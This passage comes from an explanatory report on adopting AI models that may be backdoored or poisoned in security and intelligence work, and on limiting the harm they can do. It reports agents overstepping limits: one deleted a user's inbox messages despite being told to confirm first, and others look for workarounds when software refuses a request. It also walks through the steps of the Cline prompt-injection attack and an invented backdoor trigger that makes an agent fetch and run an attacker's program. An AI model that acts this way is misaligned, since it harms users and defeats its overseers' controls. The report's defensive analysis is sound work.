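For nine models, this gives about 2.2. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model 71.8%. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong on 9% of the items. Some of the errors are debatable, because people also disagree on many of the items and Kohli used the majority view of 100 people as the right answer.

A second model from another family may still accept the same false claims as the first. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on true and false claims, mostly using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another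 type, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. It ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the accuracy of the two models matters at least as much as who made them.

These averages suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is somewhat high for a typical pair. At correlations of 0.26 to 0.39, two models that each err 5% of the time would err together on 1.5% to 2.1% of outputs, still at least six times the independent rate. Tests with a fixed set of answers may also overstate how well panels would write summaries. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that on open-ended mathematics and coding problems, all the models failed together 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as their pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model almost always had the right answer.

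Asking one model the same question repeatedly is an even weaker check. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to hard science and mathematics questions and concluded that a model's agreement with itself is not a reliable confidence score. A model can repeat a mistake because it has memorised a bad shortcut or tends to pick the first option in a list.

Gorbett and colleagues describe an easy check for contradictions. The company can ask a model in separate requests whether an alert is harmful and whether it is harmless. If the model answers yes to both, one answer must be wrong, and the company can tell this without knowing which. If two models both contradict themselves on the same alert, they share an error. The check misses a model whose answers are consistent but wrong, which may well be true of a slanted or backdoored model.

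How well a second model protects against deliberate manipulation depends on the attacker's method. If someone tampered with one supplier's checkpoint, an unrelated model will probably not have the same backdoor. If someone poisoned web pages that both developers collected, both models may have it. Two models that read the same poisoned document or hidden instruction can also both fail, even if their training differed. A second check is therefore more useful when it uses different evidence, such as a separate log or another newspaper.

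### Whether people catch wrong advice

Many organisations rely on a person to catch the model's errors. Azhari (2025), a lawyer at the security company Sysdig, calls human oversight the missing link in trust in generative AI, but offers no evidence on how well people do it. Experiments suggest that people are less reliable at it than this approach assumes.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran a large experiment on a national-security task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each person answered, then usually received a recommendation said to come from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right.

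People who were least familiar with AI switched their answers after AI advice 19% of the time, compared with 29% of the time for people with moderate familiarity and 22% for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI become overconfident in it, then learn its limits as they gain more knowledge. Because switching can be right or wrong, these figures measure reliance on AI in general, not only automation bias.

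In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier rounds, where people could see enough to check the advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of the cases in which the AI was wrong, compared with 18.2% for the public. The cadets also responded more to a description of how well the system had been tested, which is sensible.

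Training may explain the difference, but the study can't establish that, because the cadets volunteered, knew more about AI, and took part in 2025, three years after the public. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is probably too high. The trial counts roughly match the total number of easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which a participant's first answer already agreed with the advice and there was nothing to change.

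Participants in the experiment could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation, so the researchers could not measure what people miss when a system fails to mention something. This gap matters to the intelligence unit because an analyst reading a summary that omits the sentence about troops has no wrong statement to notice.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI system gave correct advice 75% of the time. Participants overrode it in 30.5% of trials, usually when it was right. They rejected about 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they reached the right answer at most 64% of the time. They would have done better by always following the system. Changing how the system presented its advice affected how often people followed it, but not how well they distinguished correct advice from wrong advice.

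Showing reviewers a model's explanation can make them less accurate. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared raters who worked alone with raters who had various kinds of AI help. When the model was wrong, showing its verdict with evidence and reasoning cut the odds of a correct rating by more than half. For a rater who would be right 70% of the time alone, that would lower accuracy to about 52%. Showing the verdict without an explanation had a smaller effect, which could have been due to chance. The explanation comes from the same model as the verdict, and it can be persuasive even when it is wrong.

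Pfaff (2026) raises the same concern about intelligence work in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note in the CIA's journal. Pfaff argues that analysts may give AI assessments too much weight because the assessments sound authoritative, and may then pass a false sense of understanding on to colleagues. The note reports no experiment, but the results on explanations support its argument.

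Evidence from working security teams mostly concerns how staff use models, and less often whether they catch the models' errors. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites a study of 3,090 queries that 45 security analysts sent over ten months. The analysts mainly asked for help interpreting technical data and improving their writing, and made the decisions themselves. They averaged only about seven queries each a month, so analysts who use models more heavily might not keep making the decisions themselves. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), security practitioners named over-reliance as a central concern.

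A more accurate model does not remove the problem. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. After a thousand good rankings, the company's analysts will probably check the next one less closely, which would help an attacker with a rarely used backdoor.

The company can measure how often its analysts catch the model's errors by mixing alerts with deliberately wrong rankings into the normal queue. *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do* (2025) describes a laboratory version in which a hostile chatbot gave some participants security advice. The chatbot recommended very short passwords, among other things, and gave false reasons, such as that modern practice no longer requires long ones. The company's test should include false reasons too, since a manipulated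 model could supply them. If the model errs on 5% of alerts and analysts catch 39% of its errors, about 3% of all alerts will still be ranked wrongly.

Analysts should also record their own view before they see the model's. This lets a supervisor review every change, though it did not stop people in the aircraft experiments from switching to wrong answers. Recording views takes time, so the company might require it only for a sample of alerts and for those involving its most important systems.

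### Language models as advisers in simulated crises

Recommendations in a crisis combine forecasts with judgements of intent, the two kinds of output that are hardest to check. The first studies of using language models for crisis advice date from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated in wargames between invented countries, in rare cases to the use of nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated conflict between the US and China.

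The concern remains with newer models. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each model used tactical nuclear weapons in between 64% and 86% of its games. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

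These rates are probably weak evidence of how a model would advise an official. The models were playing to win, and nearly every game ended in a knockout. The scenarios also varied with the deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a role closer to an adviser's. Eight models were asked to recommend one of several actions in 151 scenarios written by international-relations experts, about half of them on escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of answers, and almost all of these were threats. The model that recommended use most often did so in 1.9% of answers, and it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

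Questions about escalation have no agreed right answer, so the rates at which models choose to escalate do not show that a model is too aggressive. Inconsistent answers are easier to criticise. Jensen and colleagues asked each model every question five times, with the options in random order, and all five answers matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) changed only the language of an invented crisis, and some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English.

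Suppliers have since released newer models, which may be more consistent. The unit can easily check its own model by asking it the same question five times, with the options reordered and in both languages its analysts use. If the recommendation changes, the analyst should discard it. Even a consistent recommendation could reflect a slant, so the analyst would still have the difficulty of judging intent.

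### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI had contributed. The newsletter's headline overstates these findings by naming only AI.

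Palantir, which supplies the Maven targeting system that US forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because the review has not been published. None of these accounts alleges that anyone poisoned the data. Maven combines image recognition with many other kinds of data, so the case concerns AI decision aids in general, not language models specifically.

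If the reported findings are right, people could have checked the decisive fact. It is much easier to establish whether a building is in use as a school than what a government intends, and a recent image might have been enough. But Kahn and colleagues cite reports that Maven gave commanders information in minutes that used to take hours or days. A faster process leaves less time for such a check unless someone requires it.

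Better provenance would have helped only if someone had checked the image's date. An old satellite image can be genuine, unaltered and correctly labelled, and still fail to show what stands there now. A second AI system that used the same image would probably have made the same mistake. The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* reports that US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. That should reduce the risk much more if the AI uses newer or independent evidence than if it rereads the same files.

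Stale data can mislead both invented organisations. The company's inventory might list a server as a test machine although it has held payroll records since the spring, and the model would rank an intrusion there too low. The unit's collection might describe a port as it was before a naval unit moved in. Both organisations could show the date of the newest supporting evidence beside each output, and require a fresh check when that evidence is older than a set limit. The limit might be a month for a server, but it should be hours for a building that someone proposes to strike.

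## Limiting the harm a manipulated model can do

A buyer cannot rule out that a model has been manipulated, but it can limit the harm the model's output can do. A language model only produces text. When it works as an agent, ordinary software reads that text and turns it into commands, messages or changes to records. Limits in that software, or in the operating system beneath it, apply regardless of what the model learned in training.

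Limits written into the model's instructions are much weaker. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), written by six agencies from five countries, advises organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" over efficiency. It also advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A security team's logs are arguably too sensitive to qualify, so a company that uses an agent to analyse them needs strong limits on what the agent can do.

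Suppose the invented company lets its triage agent run commands to gather evidence about alerts, and an alert contains a file path with the company's name in it. The path triggers a backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted, and the model writes a command to download and run a program from an attacker's server.

### Minimal permissions

The agent's account should have only the access its task requires. An agent that ranks alerts needs to read alerts and logs and write a rank and a short explanation. If its account cannot run commands, the attack fails because the agent cannot start the attacker's program. If the account can run commands, the program gets the same access as the agent, so it cannot open payroll records unless the agent could.

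Restricting an agent's access limits the damage from backdoors, prompt injection and ordinary errors, even if nobody has recognised the problem. It does not prevent the agent from misusing the access it legitimately has, so an agent with permission to close alerts can still close the wrong ones.

Tight permissions make the agent less useful, because analysts must collect by hand any evidence it cannot reach. Someone also has to review the permissions as the task changes. The agencies give the example of a procurement agent whose broad access to financial systems, email and contracts is never reviewed after launch. An attacker who compromises a minor tool connected to the agent can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs show only the activity of a trusted agent. For high-impact actions, the agencies recommend issuing credentials only when the agent needs them.

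### Isolation from networks and credentials

A *sandbox* is a closed-off environment in which the agent's commands run. The company's sandbox might allow connections only to the log store and the model's supplier, so the download would fail. The attempt would also be a strong warning sign, because ranking alerts never requires a program from an unknown server.

Isolation stops backdoors and injected instructions from fetching outside code or sending data directly to an attacker. It does not stop them from deleting files inside the sandbox, and data can still leave through permitted channels, such as a ticket that the system emails to a contractor. The sandbox should also contain no passwords or keys for other systems.

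Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The company's sandboxed agent could not check a suspicious web address with an outside service until an engineer opened a route to that service. The intelligence unit would lose less from sandboxing, since its model already runs on a closed network.

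### How a triage agent exposed Cline's credentials

An incident in February 2026 involved an agent much like the company's. Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, had used Claude to triage the bug reports that people filed on GitHub, where it keeps its code. Anyone could file a report, and the triage agent could run commands. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could get from a bug report to the company's publishing credentials:

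1. The attacker writes instructions in the title of a bug report, and the agent follows them.
2. The agent cannot change Cline's code, but it shares a cache (a temporary store of files) with the system that builds Cline's nightly releases.
3. The attacker fills the cache until GitHub discards the genuine files, then adds altered ones.
4. The release system loads the altered files and runs the attacker's code, which can now read the credentials for publishing new versions.

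A security researcher reported the weakness on 1 January, but Cline did not act until he made it public on 9 February. Cline then removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. But it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public site that distributes software packages, and left the exposed one active.

On 17 February, someone used that token to publish a version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) lists the culprit as unknown. The release stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). Cline says that OpenClaw is a legitimate project and that nobody received malicious code, but whoever used the token could have distributed some.

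The Cline attack used prompt injection, and there is no sign that training data was poisoned. A backdoored model with the same access could have caused the same harm. The agent had fairly narrow permissions on the code, but the isolation failed because of a shared cache, which few people would think of as a connection. The invented company should therefore check which caches, folders and accounts its agent shares with other systems. Cline now says any similar automation will be read-only and unable to run commands.

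### Lists of permitted actions

An *allow list* specifies the only actions that the agent's software will carry out. The company's list might include fetching a named server's logs for a given hour. It would not include downloading and running a program, so the software would reject that command even without a sandbox.

The list of permitted commands has to be specific. An entry that allows any Python program allows almost anything, because a Python program can download files, delete them or start other programs. By June 2026, about half the active users of the command-line version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had written their own rules for permitted commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that many of these rules were this broad.

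*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents look for another way to finish a task when the software refuses a request. This is often useful, but a manipulated agent might find a route that whoever set the software's restrictions overlooked. A company could pause the agent and alert an analyst after a few refusals.

An allow list stops a backdoor that needs an unusual action, but not one that uses a permitted action such as closing an alert. A series of permitted actions can also cause harm that no single one would. The company can reduce this risk by limiting how many alerts the agent may close in an hour and by barring it from acting on the most important servers. The main drawback of an allow list is inflexibility, which matters most during a new kind of attack, when analysts may want the agent to do something that is not on the list.

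### Human approval for irreversible steps

The software can hold some actions until a person approves them. The agencies recommend this where a mistake would have serious consequences, for example before an agent resets a system, connects to an outside network or deletes important records. They say the system's designers or operators should decide which actions need approval, because an agent that makes this decision could exempt its own actions. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

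In the company's case, an analyst would see a request to download a program from an unfamiliar address and could refuse it. The decision is harder if the request is only "run setup.py", because the danger is inside the file. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the request. It also cites research showing that the action a person approves can differ from the one the software carries out. The request should therefore show the expected effect and where the file came from, and the software should recheck the file's hash before running it.

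Human approval can block any visibly harmful request from a manipulated model, but it is slow. An infected laptop detected at three in the morning might stay on the network until someone wakes up to approve its removal.

### What happens when people approve too often

Anthropic tested approval requests with 1,053 paid testers who were using its coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

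The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful. In normal use, people approve 97% of the agent's requests, although most of those are probably harmless. They reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so people may pay more attention when asked to approve a whole plan than when asked about each command.

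An automated check by another model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89.0%. People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic published these results to support making the automated check its default, and the test used only obviously dangerous commands. In a separate trial, the improved check still missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to defeat it. A company using the check would also rely on a second model with unknown training data, perhaps from the same supplier as the first. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

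Yan's independent study found a smaller problem with human approval and no clear advantage for automated checks. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds worked through a simulated day in which an agent attempted 18 actions, seven of them outside the assigned task. The published figures imply that people who approved each action let through about 40% of the out-of-task actions. An automated reviewer let through about 46%. These actions were less obviously wrong than the dangerous commands in Anthropic's study, which may explain much of the difference between the two results.

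A third group in Yan's study set standing rules in advance, such as whether the agent could spend money. This cut the number of requests from 18 to about 11, but about 60% of the unwanted actions went through. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the unwanted actions when the agent asked. Choosing "never" instead would have blocked the actions those rules covered.

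Reports of real damage also show users letting agents act without review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the approval request did not make the command's effect clear.

If the company received 3,000 alerts a day and its agent asked for one approval per alert, the team would get 125 requests an hour. The company would do better to forbid actions that triage never needs, allow harmless ones automatically, and ask analysts to approve only a few each day.

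### Fixed model versions

The company can keep using one tested version of its model and agent software until the next version has done well on its private test alerts. This protects against a manipulated update if the tests expose the problem or someone else discovers it during the delay. It does not protect against a backdoor in the version already in use. If the backdoor in the example had been there from the start, the agent would have written the same command.

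Delaying software updates by even a day can help. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a tampered copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension that was available for about 11 hours on 29 October in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor. The editor updates extensions automatically by default, and the company behind it estimated that no more than 5,000 users were affected. Anyone who had turned off automatic updates and waited until the next day to update would have avoided the tampered copy.

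Choosing a fixed version works only if the software checks that it has loaded that version. Four major coding agents requested the approved version of a plug-in but never verified that the code they received matched it, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). Researchers disclosed the flaw in September.

Delaying updates also delays security fixes, so the company needs a shorter test for urgent ones. A supplier that hosts the model may eventually withdraw the old version. The unit can keep using its downloaded model indefinitely, but its information about events will become out of date.

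### Logs that allow a decision to be reconstructed

For every alert, the company should record the model and software versions, the full input (including any retrieved documents), the output, each command and its result, and any human approval. In the example, the log would contain the file path, the command and the failed download. Analysts could then search for other alerts containing the same path.

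Organizations need logs because, as Microsoft warns, a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow. The agent must not be able to write to its own logs, or a manipulated model could delete the evidence. The agencies give the example of an agent that installs security updates. A malicious insider asks it to "clean up" the firewall logs at the same time, and it does so because its permissions allow it.

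Logs can help the company detect an attack and see what it affected, though they do not stop it. Storage should be cheap. If each alert involved 20,000 tokens at about four bytes each, 3,000 alerts a day would take up less than 100 gigabytes a year. Finding the important entries is harder, because agents' logs are often repetitive and loosely structured. The logs also gather sensitive material in one place, so the company has to protect them as carefully as the original records.

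### Harm that needs no action by the model

The unit's model can do harm even if it is only allowed to read articles and write summaries. If it leaves out the sentence about troops arriving at the port, a sandbox or allow list will not stop it, because the model has done nothing that they forbid. An analyst believes the summary, and an official may then act on it. An approval step would not help either if the person approving the report has read only the summary.

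*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* uses a formal model of agents to argue that a control on one layer of a system cannot detect an attack confined to another. For example, a limit on commands cannot show whether a summary is complete.

The company faces a milder form of the same problem. Its controls could stop the downloaded program, but a different backdoor could make the model rank an intrusion as harmless, and an analyst might then ignore it. Both organisations still need people to check a sample of outputs against the original evidence. Fixed model versions and logs help only later, when staff need to trace which summaries or rankings a suspect model produced.

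### Responding to suspected poisoning

An organisation should decide in advance who can withdraw a model. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) makes the incident commander accountable for taking the model offline, while engineers do the work and legal staff advise. Official guidance is less developed. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) classed data poisoning as a cybersecurity incident, but NIST was still planning to update its response practices for attacks on AI.

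A single unexplained attempt to run outside code is reason enough for the company to suspend the agent. Engineers should cancel its credentials, save the logs and, if they have access to it, the exact model version, and switch to another way of ranking alerts, such as the simple rules the company used before. If nobody has maintained those rules, managers may feel unable to withdraw the model even when they suspect an attack.

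The team then needs to find out whether the cause was in the input or the model. It can remove parts of the alert and rerun the altered version in an isolated copy of the system. If the command appears only when the alert contains a hidden instruction, the cause is probably prompt injection. If an ordinary file path is enough to trigger the command, a backdoor is more likely. The test needs many repetitions, because a backdoor that works on 2% of independent attempts has only a 33% chance of appearing in 20 runs. About 150 runs are needed for a 95% chance.

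The search for affected decisions should go back to the day the suspect version entered service, which may be long before anyone noticed a problem. Cline audited every release back to the day it introduced its triage agent, almost two months before the unauthorised release. At 3,000 alerts a day, 60 days of use would leave 180,000 alerts to review. Analysts could begin with those containing the suspected trigger and those on important systems. An unrelated model could rank the rest again, and people could examine the alerts that the two models ranked differently. Finding no errors in a random sample of 300 would not rule out an error rate just under 1%, which could mean almost 1,800 wrong rankings.

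Restoring an earlier version works if the manipulation arrived with an update or in the company's own fine-tuning data. It may not work if the backdoor came from pretraining, because earlier versions built on the same base model could contain it too. In that case the company needs a model built on a different base. Before restoring the agent's permissions, engineers should test the replacement with the suspected trigger and confirm directly which version is running. Cline, for example, had relied on a management page that showed no active tokens, although the exposed token still worked.

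The unit has to trace how people used the model's output, as well as where it went in its computer systems. It can use its logs to identify the summaries the model wrote, but analysts must also record which reports relied on those summaries. Linguists should reread the original articles behind the most important reports, and the unit should send corrections to every official who received a report that proves wrong.

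## Which uses to adopt, restrict or avoid

Technical restrictions make many uses of an untrusted model acceptable, but they take time and money, and a few uses remain dangerous even with them. An organisation therefore has to decide on each use separately.

### Five questions about each use

A security team can sort the uses it is considering by asking:

1. How bad is the worst outcome?
2. Can the organisation undo it?
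3. Can someone check the output in time?
4. Would a capable adversary gain from corrupting it?
5. Can outsiders feed the model input?

The worst outcome depends on what the model is allowed to do and what people do with its output, so the team has to describe each use precisely. "Alert triage" is too broad a description. If the invented company's model summarises an alert for an analyst who also sees the logs, a bad summary usually wastes a few minutes. But if the model closes an alert that no one has read, an intruder may stay on the network for months.

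Some outcomes are easier to reverse than others. An administrator can reconnect a laptop in a minute, but nobody can undo a missile strike or the theft of a customer database.

Organizations should judge human checking by what staff do on a busy day. Anthropic's testers refused fewer than one in seven plainly dangerous commands, so an approval button alone is a poor check.

An adversary is capable if it could plausibly get text into a training set, tamper with a published model or recruit someone at the supplier. Criminals would gain if a model ranked an alert too low, and a foreign intelligence service would gain from a wrong assessment of its own government's plans, but hardly anyone would gain from corrupting the minutes of a staff meeting.

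Input from outsiders can carry hidden instructions or the trigger for a backdoor. If only the organisation's own staff write the input, an attacker must rely on the trigger appearing by chance or on an insider typing it.

The team should avoid a use for now if its worst outcome is grave and permanent and nobody can reliably check the output in time. It should adopt a use if mistakes would be minor, or if staff will reliably catch or reverse them. It should restrict the uses in between, with limits that make mistakes less harmful, easier to catch or easier to reverse. If an adversary would gain from a mistake and outsiders can supply input, the team should choose the stricter category when in doubt.

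### A break-even rule

A simple calculation can help with uses whose costs and benefits the team can put in money. It is an illustration, not a published standard. Let *p* be the chance that the model contains a manipulation relevant to the use. The expected yearly loss from manipulation is then:

*expected loss* = *p* × *t* × (1 − *c*) × *L*

Here *t* is the chance that something triggers the manipulation during the year, *c* is the share of triggered cases that people or software catch in time, and *L* is the loss from a case they miss. If *B* is the yearly benefit, the organisation should adopt the use only if:

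*p* < *B* / (*t*(1 − *c*)*L*)

*B* should already exclude running costs and the cost of ordinary errors. The table applies the rule to two uses at the company, with invented figures.

| | Alert summaries | Autonomous network response |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit (*B*) | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Chance of triggering (*t*) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share caught in time (*c*) | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss if missed (*L*) | $2 million | $50 million |
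| Break-even chance of manipulation | 4 | About 4.4% |

For alert summaries, the break-even chance of manipulation is 400,000 / (0.5 × 0.1 × 2,000,000) = 4. A probability cannot exceed 1, so even certain manipulation would not rule this use out. If analysts caught fewer of the model's errors than assumed, the chance of manipulation would still have to be high to rule it out. The break-even chance would be about 66% if they caught only 39% of errors, as in one of the experiments on human oversight, and 40% if they caught none.

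Taken literally, the rule would let the company keep using a model that it knew had a backdoor. That would be a mistake in measuring *B*, which should be the benefit over the best alternative. Once the company knows about the backdoor, that alternative is a different model that writes equally good summaries, so the benefit of keeping the old one is close to zero.

For autonomous response, the break-even chance is 1,000,000 / (0.5 × 0.9 × 50,000,000), or about 4.4%. No test or survey of large models has established the real chance, though many people would guess that it is lower. The other inputs are uncertain too. If a wrongly triggered shutdown cost $200 million instead of $50 million, the break-even chance would fall to 1.1%.

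The company has more control over the possible loss than over the probability. Suppose it lets the model isolate only office laptops, a few at a time. The benefit might fall to $600,000 and the possible loss to $2 million, which would raise the break-even chance to about 67%. A clean result from a scan that misses most kinds of backdoor would barely change the company's estimate of *p*.

### Where the rule fails

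The rule compares averages, which is a mistake when a single loss could destroy the organisation. Suppose the chance of manipulation is 2% and the company has $30 million in reserve. Autonomous response then gains the company $550,000 a year on average, so the rule favours adoption. But the company has a 0.9% chance of losing $50 million, more than its reserve, in the first year. If it keeps the same model for ten years and the chance of triggering stays the same each year, the risk of such a loss rises to almost 2%. A large bank might accept that risk, but a company that the loss would bankrupt probably should not.

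Deaths are even harder to fit into the rule, because an intelligence unit or an army has no sensible figure for *B* or *L*. It is better to decide first which outcomes are unacceptable, refuse any use that could cause them unless there is a reliable check, and apply the rule only to the remaining uses.

The rule also misleads when many organisations use the same model. Suppose 1,000 companies adopt autonomous response, each with a 2% chance of manipulation. If their models were unrelated, about nine companies would suffer a loss in a typical year, and insurers could spread the cost. If they all used one model, there would be a 98% chance that none suffered a loss and a 2% chance that about 450 did. The average is still nine, but if the model were manipulated, about 450 companies would compete for the same few specialists to restore their networks, so each would lose more than it had assumed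 when it did the calculation alone.

A widely used model is also a more attractive target, so *p* may rise as more organisations adopt it. A single buyer has little reason to count the harm to others. Regulators, insurers and the supplier are better placed to do so.

### Sorting real uses

| Use | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting shift reports and routine papers | Adopt | The person who signs the paper knows the facts and reads it before anyone acts on it |
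| Summarising alerts for an analyst who sees the logs | Adopt | The analyst can check the summary within minutes |
| Ranking alerts | Restrict | Intruders write part of the input and gain from a low rank |
| Writing code | Restrict | Tests and review catch many faults before release, but a hidden security flaw could reach every customer |
| Staff vetting | Restrict | Applicants supply much of the input, and a wrong clearance may stay hidden for years |
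| Intelligence assessment with the model as the only source | Avoid for now | Readers cannot see what the model left out, and a foreign state gains directly from an error |
| Target selection | Avoid for now | An error can kill people, and fast planning leaves little time for checks |
| Unattended network response | Avoid for now | The model acts before anyone can check, and an intruder can write the input that sets it off |

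If the model ranks alerts, a person should still review every alert from the company's most important systems, whatever its rank, and a random sample of the rest. The company should set tighter limits on letting the model close alerts, because people usually don't look at a closed alert again. It could begin by letting the model close one common type of false alarm, and keep the closed alerts for later review.

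A coding model should work on a copy of the software and have no credentials to release it. Someone other than the person who requested the code should review any change to logins, payments or network access. The Pentagon also allows AI-assisted software development under conditions rather than banning it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* that its guidance took effect on 8 September.

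Staff vetting means checking whether applicants or employees pose a security risk. It is slow and involves few cases, so a vetting officer can read each file in full. The model can organise the file, for example by listing employment gaps with a link to each document. It should not score people, because a score would influence the officer and a wrong one might go unnoticed for years. A foreign intelligence service could also hide instructions to the model in an application. The organisation can test for slant by changing an applicant's name, nationality or university and comparing the results.

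### What evidence would move the "avoid" uses

An intelligence unit could learn a lot about what its model omits by having linguists read every article on a chosen set of subjects for three months and note which important facts the model's assessments left out. A good result could justify relying on the model alone for low-stakes subjects, such as monthly cargo figures, but it would not rule out a backdoor that responds to one port's name. A model with open training data would provide better evidence, because linguists could search the data too. For an important assessment, the unit should add an independent source, which is often faster than testing the model.

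Target selection could move from "avoid" to "restrict" only with evidence about the people and procedures as well as the model. A skilled opposing team would have to try, and fail, to corrupt or deceive the whole system. Operators working at wartime speed would also have to reject nearly all the false targets that testers mixed into their lists. Even then, a person would have to confirm each target using recent evidence that the model did not select.

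A narrow image-recognition system might meet this standard sooner than a language model, because a military can train it on images that its own staff took and labelled. Some warships already have guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, because people react too slowly. But detecting fast objects on a collision course is far simpler than judging whether a building is a school.

For unattended network response, the company could start by having the model propose actions for a person to approve. After six months it would know how often the proposals were harmful in ordinary conditions. It should also hire testers to write hostile text into the logs, and hold drills to confirm that staff can reconnect an isolated machine within minutes. If all this went well, the company could let the model isolate laptops unattended. It should not extend this to servers that run payments or a production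 line until it has a much longer record, or evidence that software limits would contain the damage even if the model had a backdoor.

### US limits on national-security uses

US policy now favours faster adoption. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to national-security staff "without delay". It replaced a 2024 memorandum and the guidance that went with it.

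That guidance included the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), which sorted uses by risk in roughly the way the five questions do. It prohibited some uses, labelled others "high-impact", and had a separate category for uses that affected federal staff. According to *National Security Memorandum on AI*, a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, the framework also set minimum standards for risk assessment and required agencies to monitor high-impact uses. It prohibited circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless readers were warned. This was less strict than avoiding such analysis altogether.

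NSPM-11 has no comparable list of uses. It requires agencies to test their AI systems and to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or materially change one without the government's knowledge and approval. The second requirement would stop a supplier from silently replacing a hosted model, but it would not address a backdoor introduced during pretraining. The memorandum does not mention data poisoning, although its definition of the "AI technology stack" includes data pipelines and labelling systems.

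Other parts of the memorandum affect how far one bad model could spread. Agencies must bring in models from several suppliers, which should reduce their dependence on any one supplier. They must also set up exchanges for sharing data and models. Agencies can more easily inspect a shared dataset once and thoroughly, but if it is poisoned, the exchange could spread it to several of them.

In a national-security memorandum, the White House ordered a new governance policy for national-security systems by early September 2026 and standard testing methods by early October. Both deadlines have passed, but some of the results may be classified, so a contractor should ask its agency which rules now apply. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.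 EPIC is a privacy advocacy group and objects mainly on civil-liberties grounds, but an agency that weakens its review of sensitive uses may also miss unreliable ones.

### Rules on weapons and targeting

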